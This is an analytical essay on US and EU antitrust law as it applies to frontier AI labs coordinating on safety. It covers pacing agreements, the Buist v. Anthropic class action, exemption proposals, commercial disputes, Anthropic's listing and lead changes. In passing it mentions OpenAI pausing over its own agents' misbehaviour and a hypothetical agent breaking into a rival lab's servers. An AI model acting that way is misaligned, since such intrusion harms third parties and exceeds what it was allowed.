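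Executives who make an unlawful agreement can go to prison for up to ten years, though prosecutors reserve criminal charges for plain cartels. Customers can recover three times what they lost. Suppose 20 million people subscribe to the labs' chatbots, and a court finds that an unlawful slowdown made each subscription worth $1 a month less for six months. The loss would be $120 million, so the labs would owe $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one lab.

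### Five kinds of cooperation

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways labs could work together, from sharing incident reports to pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold, and courts would treat these approaches very differently.

| What the labs do | Likely treatment | What would change the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share a vulnerability | Rule of reason; very probably lawful | Higher if they also discuss prices or launch plans |
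| Test each other's models | Rule of reason; probably lawful | Higher if they agree to hold back any model that fails |
| Adopt a common standard | Rule of reason; lawful if the process is fair | Higher if the standard shuts out competitors |
| Agree on release dates | Courts might condemn it outright | Lower for a short delay to repair a shared flaw |
| Agree to slow research | Courts might condemn it outright | Lower if a law requires the same pace of everyone |

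Sharing a vulnerability is the easiest case. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said in a joint statement that companies could properly exchange technical information about cyberattacks. A legal analysis on Mondaq notes that the statement covered information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, which reveal little to a competitor about a company's prices, output or plans. Details of a jailbreak that works on both Claude and Gemini seem similar in this respect. Warnings about dangerous capabilities, which the Frontier Model Forum's agreement also covers, carry somewhat more legal risk because they may reveal when a lab plans to release a model.

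When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models already on sale, and each company still decided for itself what to release. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety but more legally sensitive. An outside tester could reduce the legal concern by telling each lab about the dangers in its own model and nothing about its rival's release schedule.

Common standards are generally lawful, but companies have abused them. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit feared competition from plastic. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the leading American electrical code and had them vote against plastic at its annual meeting. The steel companies cited a real concern, that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, but in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused them immunity from antitrust liability. The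 standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch could face a similar complaint if it adopted a rule that no developer of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) could satisfy, and large customers then began to demand compliance.

Labs that agree on release dates limit what customers can buy and when. An agreement to delay briefly while fixing a specific flaw is easier to defend. After researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors in 2017, chip and software companies prepared their fixes together and kept the flaws secret until January 2018. The secrecy protected users while the companies worked, and each company could keep selling its other products as it liked.

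An agreement to slow research has a fairly close precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development and installation of pollution controls. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. Unlike the carmakers, whose alleged delay kept cars dirtier, AI labs would slow down to make their products safer. The hardest legal question about such an agreement is whether a judge may consider that difference.

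### The engineers who called competition dangerous

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional code that forbade engineers to bid against one another on price. Clients had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The Society defended the rule as a safety measure, arguing that engineers competing on price would spend less time on their designs and that people would die in badly designed buildings.

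No justice voted to uphold the ban, and the Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the country, so defendants may not argue in court that it is bad for their industry. The justices pointed out that badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people, and that an exception for dangerous products would come close to repealing the statute. The Society could take its argument to Congress.

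The Court reached this result under the rule of reason. Labs could therefore still lose even if their pause was not condemned outright, because a judge would weigh its effects on competition and might refuse to count the disaster it prevented. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the case arguably rules out weighing safety against competition, and fears that if safety could excuse a restraint, companies would offer many other social goals as excuses.

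### Whether an AI pause is different

The most obvious difference is the scale of the danger, since a badly designed bridge may kill hundreds of people, while some of the labs' own founders believe that AI could kill everyone. But the Court's reasoning did not depend on how many people might die. The usual argument for pacing, that competition pushes each lab to take risks it would rather avoid, is almost the same as the engineers' argument about low bids.

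The labs would do better to present safety as a benefit to competition. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court took seriously the idea that limits on dentists' advertising might help patients who can't judge a dentist's claims. AI customers can't easily judge whether a model is safe either, so a common standard might help them choose and make them more willing to buy. This argument works well for testing and standards but poorly for a pause, since customers would get less of the product.

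The labs could also argue that a disaster at one of them would ruin the whole market, so a pause would preserve competition in the long run. The formal models of AI races support this argument if the hazard is high enough. But to prove the hazard in court, the labs would have to give evidence that their own products could cause a catastrophe, and a judge might still see their case as a restatement of the engineers' argument. In 2021, in a case about payments to college athletes, the Supreme Court repeated that serving important social goals doesn't excuse a restraint of trade.

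The legal risk of a pause might depend more on its design than on its purpose. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes a scheme in which developers stop certain research when a model fails a safety test and resume once they have adequate precautions. In its four versions, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree to pause together, let one shared auditor decide when all must pause, or pause because a law requires it. Competition law creates few problems for a company that pauses alone or obeys a statute. Most of the risk comes from an agreement or a shared auditor, which labs could set up without waiting for Congress.

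### The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these products in federal court in northern California. According to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026), they want to represent every individual in the United States who has bought a subscription since 12 September. Their case can be divided into six claims, and the companies have a plausible answer to most of them.

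1. The four companies compete for the same customers. They could hardly deny this.

2. They agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the approving posts by Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptances. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, quotes them as saying that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The companies can answer that praising an essay commits nobody to anything. Musk's whole acceptance was "Dario is right", and none of the four named a speed or a date. *Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs only so far, because those distributors did what the letter asked, while Google released four new models in the weeks after the essay.

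3. The coordination began by July, when employees and leaders of AI companies signed a statement about competitive pressure. But that statement asked the US government for help, and the Supreme Court has held since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961) that competitors may lobby together. The plaintiffs accept this in principle. They don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The weeks of private talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are a bigger problem for the defence, because outsiders don't know what the three discussed.

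4. The companies knew that they were taking a legal risk, since Amodei wrote that some conversations would need a waiver and Altman replied that OpenAI needn't wait for one. But careful people also ask what the law allows, and Altman was writing about giving the public confidence in safety, which needn't involve a common pace.

5. Safety is no excuse. The plaintiffs don't allege that the companies' fears are fake. They argue, in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". After the engineers' case, this is probably their strongest claim.

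6. Subscribers lose because the products improve more slowly than they otherwise would. The plaintiffs would have to show how good ChatGPT or Gemini would have become without the alleged agreement. Very little could have changed in the six days before they sued, and OpenAI can explain its September pause by its own agents' misbehaviour. To win an order against future conduct, though, the plaintiffs need to show only a threat of harm.

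The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order forbidding the companies from jointly limiting development speed, computing, training, or release dates. Each company could still slow down on its own. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also thinks AI could kill everyone, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. He objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. The plaintiffs call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's responsibility with collective restraint, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

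The second claim looks weakest, and the suit could well fail on it. But the companies' best defence is that they have not agreed on a pace, and they would lose that defence if they ever did. Lawyers at all four companies would therefore have reason to keep future talks vague, even though vague promises are the hardest to check.

The case is still at an early stage, and by early December the court was not known to have ruled on whether the alleged agreement existed or broke the law. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take its dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge has since refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

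Other plaintiffs want the companies to do more than slow down. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* describes a suit that four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed in a California state court in November. They argue that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI endanger the public and so violate the state's unfair competition law, and they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. The two suits are compatible, because a company that stopped under a court order or by its own choice would satisfy both sets of plaintiffs.

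### What officials and the companies want

Antitrust officials of both parties have been unenthusiastic about an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, whose agency is also examining the labs' safety practices, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that large companies could use the rules to keep smaller ones out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, thinks existing law can deal with dangerous products and does not exempt AI.

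Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in September, also thought existing law was sufficient, but he offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance. Its position may change, because President Trump in July nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under Biden, argues that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. He adds that companies can make safe products without coordinating.

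All four officials believe existing law is enough, which is reassuring for a lab that wants to warn a competitor about a jailbreak but closer to a refusal for labs that want to agree on a slower pace. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins makes the same distinction. The firm considers joint testing and threat sharing lawful, but it calls the rule of reason a fragile basis for defending a pact to slow innovation.

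The companies' requests vary. Anthropic told a federal agency in 2024 that it wanted guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows, and Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much broader exemption that would let AI companies pursue a coordinated slowdown. The companies may have asked different people for different things. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, *Washington Monthly*, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes another way to structure safety talks.

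Congress came fairly close to giving AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured one in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. It apparently did not survive later negotiations.

The White House Accord offers the companies no protection either, although the president brought them together. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and encouraged their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that officials' approval gave them no immunity without an act of Congress. The Accord's signatories are probably safe in promising audits, but Trump's signature would not protect them if they began to discuss release dates at their regular meetings.

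### Comparing the remedies

Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation even when the legal worry has little basis. Labs also have less official advice since 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had published in 2000. Felstead proposes new guidance and new legislation modelled on existing laws about sharing information and joint research.

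| Remedy | Protection from the government | Protection from customers' lawsuits | Could it cover a common pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states that it doesn't intend to sue | None, though a judge may find the letter persuasive | Only if the department accepted the plan |
| Guidance like the 2014 statement | Informal, for the conduct it describes | The same | Not on the 2014 model |
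| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | A guaranteed rule-of-reason test | Single instead of triple damages | No |
| Statutory exemption | Full, within its limits | Full, within its limits | Yes, if Congress wrote it that way |
| Safe harbour in return for open models | Full, within its limits | Full, within its limits | Probably not; it concerns safety, theft and distillation |

To get a business review letter, companies describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. This suits specific projects, such as a joint testing programme. The process can be slow, but early in the Covid-19 pandemic the department and the FTC promised answers on pandemic-related projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Guidance from the agencies reaches more companies at once. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, has urged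 them to issue guidance on standards and safety testing, among other subjects. Neither a letter nor guidance would have prevented the *Buist* suit, because private plaintiffs can sue whatever the government thinks.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers more protection. Congress passed it in 1984 to encourage joint research and later extended it to joint production. Companies that notify the government of a joint venture within 90 days face actual damages instead of triple damages, so the $360 million in the earlier example would fall to $120 million. Labs could use the law for a shared project to build safety tests. But it excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research, and the purpose of a pause is to restrict research. A 2004 amendment protects standards bodies but not the companies that take part, and it requires an open and balanced process, so a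 body run by three labs would probably not qualify.

Only Congress can give full protection. In 2015 it exempted companies that share information about cybersecurity threats from antitrust law, originally for ten years. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 for medical supplies. Officials supervise such agreements closely, which eases some of the worry about private cartels. But the president would have to want one, and Trump has rejected a slowdown.

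Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption, and several preferred guidance. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another thought Congress might write rules that technology soon made obsolete. These are sensible reasons to prefer guidance for testing and information sharing. But guidance isn't enough for pacing, because it can't stop private lawsuits and no agency has suggested it would approve a common pace.

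The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving labs a safe harbour to cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation. In return, labs would publish the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Startups and universities could build on these models, which partly answers Ferguson's fear of a moat. The institute also wants to win users back from Chinese models, which made up 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models.

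It concedes that the models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones but safe enough to publish, and that this range is narrow. Nobody can recall published weights if the evaluators miss something, and a regular schedule would pressure the evaluators to approve each model in time. For labs that mainly want to stop distillation, weights may seem a lot to give away in exchange for permission to share information that most lawyers think they can share already.

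Under American law, the safest way for labs to reach a common pace is to petition Congress, as the Supreme Court recommended to the engineers. Labs may jointly ask for a limit on the pace of development, and if Congress imposes one, they obey a law instead of making an agreement. Amodei's November proposal for a compulsory waiting period fits this approach well, but the approach has no effect until Congress acts, and Amodei thinks the danger may arrive before then.

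### How European law treats the same agreements

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's main rule against anticompetitive agreements, expressly forbids agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The Commission didn't accuse the companies of fixing prices.

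European law leaves more room for public benefits. An agreement is lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the gain, restricts no more than it must and leaves real competition in place. In 1999 the Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because this would benefit the environment. Labs could make a similar argument for a common safety standard. A general slowdown would be harder to defend, because it would hold back the progress that the exception is meant to reward.

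The EU also has a regulation that exempts many joint research projects. Felstead quotes its reasoning that consumers can generally expect to benefit when companies combine complementary skills. The exemption covers companies that do research together, so labs that agreed to do less of it could not rely on the exemption. He points out that the EU's AI Act instead requires every provider of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their dangers and report on them. The labs then have to take similar precautions without an agreement between them.

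## Commercial events that set the groups against each other

Even if a law or an exemption allows rivals to cooperate, they may not want to. While the leading groups discussed safety in 2025 and 2026, they cut off each other's access to products, hired away each other's researchers and sued each other. Such events endanger cooperation if they raise the reward for racing, reduce trust, or make it harder for companies to see what their rivals are doing.

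### Cutting off a rival's access

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to Claude, with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. The purchase fell through in July, the startup Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and Anthropic restored the access. The quick reversal suggests that OpenAI's planned purchase influenced Anthropic's decision more than the shortage did.

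At the end of July, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude's API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Wired reported that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude for coding shortly before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic said this broke its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI called the decision disappointing, since its own API remained open to Anthropic.

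This could have hurt safety work, because labs need access to each other's models to test them. Anthropic and OpenAI had finished their cross-testing exercise only weeks before and had not yet published the results. But Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and both companies published their results about four weeks later. They evidently kept the commercial quarrel separate from the safety work.

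OpenAI's break with Cursor, another coding tool, was more openly about trust. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI said it doubted this because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI distilled OpenAI's models.

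OpenAI's contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, so it had to judge SpaceX on Musk's record, before SpaceX had done anything wrong with Cursor. It proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, which gave the longest notice the contract allowed, and withheld all future models in the meantime.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's traffic and that the two companies were talking. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic promised more computing for Claude in Cursor, so it stood to gain from its rival's dispute. Cursor's users could also keep using OpenAI's models through their own accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Neither OpenAI nor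 Cursor is known to have confirmed whether the access ended on 12 November or the talks led to another arrangement.

OpenAI and SpaceXAI had little safety cooperation for their quarrel to disrupt. xAI was outside the Frontier Model Forum when its members signed their information-sharing agreement, and it took no part in the cross-testing. Both companies signed the White House Accord a month after the notice, but neither company's promises depend on the other's, so signing required no trust. The quarrel matters more for future cooperation. If OpenAI doesn't trust Musk's companies to keep to a software licence, which a court can enforce, it has even less reason to trust them to keep to a common pace.

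### Hiring raids and lawsuits

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory. Meta then recruited several of OpenAI's best-known researchers, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT. Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told colleagues he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". OpenAI began to revise its pay.

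When one company raids another's staff, it can change all three conditions for cooperation. The raid angers the company that loses people, and the recruits bring some knowledge of how their former employer works. It also lets a company that has fallen behind catch up faster, which makes a lead harder to keep.

Yet researchers at OpenAI and Meta kept working together on safety. On 15 July 2025, during Meta's hiring campaign, they published a joint paper with colleagues from Anthropic and Google DeepMind on monitoring models' written reasoning. They had probably done most of the work earlier, but neither company stopped them from publishing. A year later Zhao, by then Meta AI's chief scientist, signed the July 2026 call for tools to slow AI development, as did his former colleague Pachocki. Meta's hiring had therefore put someone who takes pacing seriously in a senior position, even though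 its chief executive sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown.

Companies may legally hire each other's employees, but they may not use them to obtain trade secrets. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had used several former xAI employees in this way. OpenAI denied the allegation. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself, as opposed to the employees. She allowed xAI to file a revised complaint.

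In an older suit, filed in 2024, Musk tried to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. In May 2026 a jury found against him and the judge dismissed his claims. Musk has said he will appeal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, so the dispute may continue for years.

Musk made an admission about distillation in his trial testimony, and four months later OpenAI used it to justify cutting off Cursor, which neither side had probably planned. The suit gave OpenAI reliable information about a rival's conduct, which worsened relations. This isn't necessarily bad, since trust based on ignorance wouldn't have been much use in a pacing agreement.

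Lawsuits may also discourage labs from warning each other. Suppose OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had got into SpaceXAI's servers. A frank message within the hour would help SpaceXAI contain the damage, but Musk's lawyers could later present it in court as an admission. OpenAI's lawyers might want a day to rewrite it, and by then the warning could be too late. No lab is publicly known to have held back a warning for this reason, though such cases would rarely come to light.

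### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed 17% above the offering price of $83. The company sold 956 million shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and received roughly $105 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale. Among companies that mainly sell AI models, Anthropic was the first to list. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) calls it the first frontier AI company to list, but Google, Microsoft and Meta have been public for years, and SpaceX listed in June. OpenAI is now the only one of the six leading American groups without public shareholders.

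According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They therefore have no duty to maximise profit. Under Delaware law, courts generally uphold the balance directors strike if the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless nobody of sound judgment would have approved it. A shareholder needs only about $2 million of stock to sue over the balance, and could argue that the directors gave too little weight to safety or too little to profit.

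Because the founders can outvote them, ordinary investors have little power beyond that. They would also struggle to make the Long-Term Benefit Trust do its job, because outside investors can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). So shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to release a model or delay its release.

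The pressure on Anthropic is more commercial than legal. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The article also quotes Anthropic's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful competitors. Sharma suggests that a company's finance chief should work out what a 90-day delay would cost before the board approves a launch. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If such a delay had cost it a fifth of that quarter's sales, it would have lost about $3.4 billion in revenue and, with unchanged costs, its operating loss would have grown from $0.6 billion to $4 billion.

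That would be a bad quarter, but Anthropic raised about thirty times the lost sales when it listed. A long pause would be harder to absorb. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term commitments, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. About half is due by the end of 2030, an average of almost $9 billion a month, so the money from the listing would cover roughly one year of payments. The listing makes a short delay easier to afford, even though everyone at the company can now see each day how investors react through the share price.

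Anthropic's listing also affected OpenAI. The Paypers reports that OpenAI hurried to raise money beforehand, telling investors that its growth had accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra and that further price cuts were possible. Investors can now compare the two companies every quarter, and a lab that grows more slowly for the sake of safety may have to raise money at a lower valuation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's duty to the public could lead some investors to discount its shares.

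A company that lists its shares must publish information that no safety pledge requires. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint, these probably include rival labs training models on Claude's answers. That share of Anthropic's $33 billion in revenue for the first nine months would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic has complained publicly about such copying, but violations of its terms have also brought it a lot of money.

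Anthropic must now report its results regularly, and investors can sue if it misleads them. An outsider who doubts a promised delay can look for its effects in sales and computing costs, but the accounts can't show what Anthropic did during the delay. The list of 88 risks in the prospectus is also weaker evidence than it looks, because companies name every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits.

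Public trading may make it slightly harder for AI groups to warn each other privately. News that Anthropic will delay an important model could move its share price, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all own shares. If Anthropic told Google in confidence that Anthropic's next model was too dangerous to release, Google generally couldn't trade on that knowledge. Standing confidentiality agreements could solve most of this problem, but lawyers would still have another reason to review each message before it was sent.

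The listing probably makes long restraint somewhat harder and claims about it somewhat easier to check. It has not visibly interrupted cooperation. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model, and in early December the company joined its rivals at the White House. Anthropic was already unwilling to pause alone before the listing. In February, it had dropped its general pledge to pause. In June, three days after filing its draft prospectus, it published a report that made a pause conditional on its rivals verifiably pausing too, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

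### When the lead changes hands

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each had the best available model at some point, and none has kept the lead for long. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between anonymous answers, OpenAI's GPT-4 led from May 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024. Later leads were often shorter. The number of lead changes depends on the test, because a model that is best at coding may not be best at mathematics.

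The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place with 154, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 151. The best score had been rising by about 15 points a year, so Google's lead equaled two or three months of progress.

Even a small lead can affect sales quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 145% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to a period when customers disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, although demand may also dip in summer. He thought Claude Opus 5.5 had put Anthropic back in front, at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2.

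A company that loses first place has a reason to hurry. After DeepSeek's R1 nearly matched OpenAI's best reasoning models in January 2025, Altman said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Two weeks after Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, he declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about ten days later.

There is also some evidence that companies took less care. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the testing blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, which could be partly true, since software can now run many tests that people once did by hand.

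Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took first place on Chatbot Arena. It didn't publish the model's safety report, known as a model card, until about three weeks later. Google said this was because the release was experimental, but any subscriber could already use the model. The same explanation would let any company publish its safety results after the launch they are supposed to inform.

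The companies still cooperated, from the cross-tests of 2025 to the exchange of information on distillation in 2026. The three companies that kept overtaking one another also cooperated the most, perhaps because each could expect to be both ahead and behind within the same year.

### If one group were a year ahead

Nobody knows how the groups would behave if one of them got far ahead. Suppose company A has a model a year ahead of B's and C's. That lead would be about 15 points on Epoch's index, or three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Suppose also that all three belong to an alliance whose members warn each other about dangerous capabilities and test each new model for three months before release.

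A would give more to the alliance than it received. If its model learned to break into a common type of phone, B and C would learn from A's warning that this was possible, and perhaps get a hint of how to do it. B and C's warnings would mostly be about abilities that A's models had acquired a year earlier. The three-month tests would be less of a sacrifice for A, because it would still be nine months ahead afterwards even if B and C broke the rule and kept releasing models. A company with a two-month lead would have lost it.

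A could therefore be the most careful of the three with less risk of losing its lead, as the formal models of AI races also suggest. But in the same models, cooperation depends on rivals punishing a company that stops cooperating. B and C were too far behind to do much to A by racing, so they would have had difficulty holding it to an agreement.

B and C would worry most that A might use its model to build an even better one, widening the gap every month. The fear is realistic, since Anthropic's business plan relies on using AI to build better AI. B and C also couldn't see how good A's unreleased models were. If they believed they were about to lose the whole market, they might cut their own testing in a last attempt to catch up, which could be dangerous even if A did everything right.

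The three companies would also disagree about which limit to adopt. A would prefer a compulsory wait between generations, which would preserve its lead, while B and C would prefer a ceiling on capability, which would let them catch up in about a year. Each could sincerely argue for safety and still choose the rule that suited it.

Several things might keep A in the alliance. Thieves and copiers would concentrate on A's model because it would be the best, and A might need the others' records to detect them. A would also suffer if a careless follower caused a disaster. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. A would have the most to lose from that because its business would be the most valuable, so it might gain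 by giving B and C its safety techniques for free.

It would also matter who A was. Anthropic's rivals supply much of its computing, so they might be able to put pressure on it when their contracts came up for renewal. Nobody could do the same to Google, which has its own chips and data centres. If Anthropic had a year's lead, it would also meet one condition of its promise to delay. But Memorandum, a newsletter, describes a second condition, a material risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic would have to decide whether its model met it.

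The best time to settle these questions is before anyone has such a lead. Say a rule would cost a company $12 billion if it led, because it would have to wait and share warnings, but would save it $8 billion if it trailed, because it would no longer have to rush. A company that expects to lead a third of the time would gain about $1.3 billion on average (two-thirds of $8 billion minus one-third of $12 billion) and should accept. A company with more than a 40% chance of leading should refuse. The three companies have traded places often enough that each could plausibly accept such a rule today, but a company that was already a year ahead would have to be persuaded to give something up.

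### Damaged relations and weakened norms

Most of these events hurt relations between companies without any known effect on how carefully they work.

| Event | Damage to relations | Evidence of a weaker security norm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Windsurf and OpenAI, 2025 | Distrust over commercial use | None; Anthropic kept an exception for safety testing |
| OpenAI gives notice to Cursor, 2026 | Open distrust of Musk's companies | None; they had little cooperation to lose |
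| Meta recruits from OpenAI, 2025 | Anger and a contest over pay | None; a joint safety paper appeared meanwhile |
| Musk and xAI sue OpenAI | Lasting hostility | None shown, though warnings may be slower |
| Anthropic lists its shares, 2026 | More competition for investors | None so far, after only a few weeks |
| The lead changes hands, 2025 | Little lasting damage | Some; shorter tests at OpenAI and a late safety report at Google |

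The dramatic quarrels seem to have harmed safety less than ordinary competition for first place. This may be partly because a cut-off or lawsuit targets one company and usually concerns one contract, while competition affects how much time every company thinks it has. Competition also leaves less evidence, since a lab that cuts a month of testing doesn't have to announce it.

Even the evidence from 2025 is inconclusive. Both lapses happened while rivals were overtaking each other, but OpenAI and Google gave other explanations, and neither company has said what it would have done with more time.

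Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause is clearer, because Kaplan gave competition as a reason. The blogger itbb points out in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month. But there is no sign that the investors asked for the change, and Anthropic did not blame it on a particular lawsuit, raid or launch. Kaplan's reason would have applied equally if the companies had been on excellent terms.

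## Government actions that divide the groups

A government can set AI groups against each other even when they have no quarrel of their own. It can give its business to a group that drops a restriction, so that groups that keep the restriction lose revenue. It can divide a research community along national lines, making researchers on either side afraid to work together. It can also propose rules that suit some groups better than others, and the groups may then fight over the law.

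### The Pentagon's demand

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives this history, most of which neither side disputes.

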